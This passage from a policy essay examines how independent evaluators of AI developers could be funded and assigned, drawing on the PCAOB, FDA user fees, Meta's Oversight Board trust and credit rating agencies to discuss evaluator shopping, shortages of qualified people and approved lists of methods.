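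Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework backed pooled or government funding, and support from a likely contributor makes a fund easier to start. But a developer willing to pay may still want a say in who evaluates it, so the rules for assigning evaluators will be harder to agree on than the funding.

### The levy on listed companies

Supporters of a common fund often cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned millions of dollars consulting for it.

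Listed companies and brokers have to pay the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) an "accounting support fee", and it can take legal action against those that don't. Each company's share of the fee depends on its market value, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB therefore doesn't have to please any company to keep its income.

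The levy funds only the PCAOB, though. Each listed company still pays its own auditor, which a committee of its board selects. In the model of renewal pressure, the PCAOB makes it more likely that someone will notice a bad audit and makes the consequences worse for the auditor, but the client can still switch auditors. A fund that paid evaluators directly would go further than this precedent.

Illinois has already adopted a small version of the levy. SB 315 requires large developers to pay their share of what it costs a state agency to administer the law. That agency has no duty to inspect auditors, which is the PCAOB's main job. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Illinois could fund such a body by raising its existing fee.

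American drug regulation is closer to a fund that pays for the evaluations. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have had to pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their drugs, but they don't choose the reviewers. They can still influence the system, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency first negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it will review drugs.

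### A few large contributors

Thousands of companies support the PCAOB, so it can offend any one of them without putting much of its funding at risk. An AI fund would depend on perhaps half a dozen. Suppose five developers spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $50 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion on AI, and each pays 0.05% of that into the fund. The fund gets $120 million a year, and the largest contributor supplies $50 million, or 42%. If the fund were voluntary and that company left, a fund with 300 evaluators would lose the money for about 125 of them.

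Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is funded through a trust. Meta put in an initial $130 million that it can't take back, so the board could displease the company without an immediate cut to its funding. But the board relies on Meta to add to the trust, so it comes under pressure to please the company again as the money runs down.

The usual proposal is to require companies to pay in advance, by a fixed formula. A reserve equal to the largest contributor's yearly payment would also give the fund time to recover if that company went bankrupt or challenged the levy in court. Public money could reduce the companies' share. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps the scientists who review its research separate from both funders.

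These measures deal with threats to withdraw money, but companies could still lobby Congress to lower the rate or change who runs the fund. They would also have most of the technical knowledge the fund needs to write its rules. For that reason, it seems reasonable to give industry seats on an advisory group, but not votes on assignments and budgets.

### Evaluators who compete to be lenient

Under the American laws, developers could look for the most lenient evaluator that meets the legal minimum. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that each IVO would build a track record and could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. It argues that no developer would want an IVO that charged more or was known to be slow or incompetent.

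But a developer can want an evaluator to be quick, cheap and competent without wanting it to be strict, so a well-run but lenient evaluator would suit it equally well. Losing a licence is a stronger threat. It would probably deter evaluators from inventing results, but it is much less likely to deter them from making favourable judgements on questions where experts disagree. Credit rating agencies also had official recognition before 2008, and banks still took their securities to whichever agency would give them the top rating.

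A fund that assigned evaluators would remove this kind of shopping. Short of that, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would make shopping harder, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that IVOs shouldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law already bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act could also require a developer to keep its IVO for several years and to get the under secretary's consent before replacing it.

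### Too few qualified people

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of evaluators, because many qualified people work for developers or are paid by them. A yearly compliance audit might need only a small team for a short time, but licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have continuous duties, like METR's team at Anthropic.

Each law deals with the shortage differently. Illinois sets a date and relies on the market to supply auditors by then. The FRONTIER Act delays its requirement until a licensed IVO has capacity, and the EU Code excuses developers that can't find an evaluator. The last two approaches are realistic, but they reward a developer that does little to help new evaluators get started. The European exception would be safer if the AI Office, instead of the developer, ran the search.

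Malackowski and Malackowski argue that professions develop around new technologies once people need them, and point out that American securities laws led to a profession of company auditors in the 1930s. But accountants already had exams and state licences by then. AI evaluators have neither yet, so Illinois has a less developed profession to draw on.

Evaluators can share specialists. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so an accounting firm could check governance while SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests licensing evaluators only for particular kinds of work and paying for training from the common fund. It also suggests testing evaluators' skill, as is done in forensic laboratories, and where possible not telling them which cases are tests.

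A fund could also use evaluators better by assigning them where the risk is highest. But because there are so few of them, it would sometimes have to choose between an expert who recently left the developer being evaluated and a newcomer who might miss problems.

### One payer and fewer methods

Evaluators who rely on one fund will tend to propose work that its managers like. The AI Assessment Fund would keep a list of approved methods. Koivula and Tlaie want the list to change as the technology does, but official lists usually change slowly. An evaluator that needed a committee's approval for a new method might be slower to drop a failing one than METR was to drop its trial of AI coding tools.

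Many evaluators share an outlook with developers' staff, which could make this worse. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for more attention to everyday harms in hiring, public services and other settings, and criticises current laws for focusing too much on catastrophes. Others would object to using scarce experts on those harms. A single fund would have to settle this disagreement for everyone, whereas several funders can support different priorities.

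The FRONTIER Act handles methods better than an approved list of tests would. Each IVO proposes its own tests in its licence application, explains how it will keep them up to date, and can lose the licence if they become obsolete. A common fund could adopt the same rule. It could also have people with no part in choosing evaluators award grants for new methods, as *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends, so that evaluators wouldn't lose assignments for criticising the approved tests.

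Donors and governments would need to keep paying for useful work that no law requires, such as METR's time horizon measurements.
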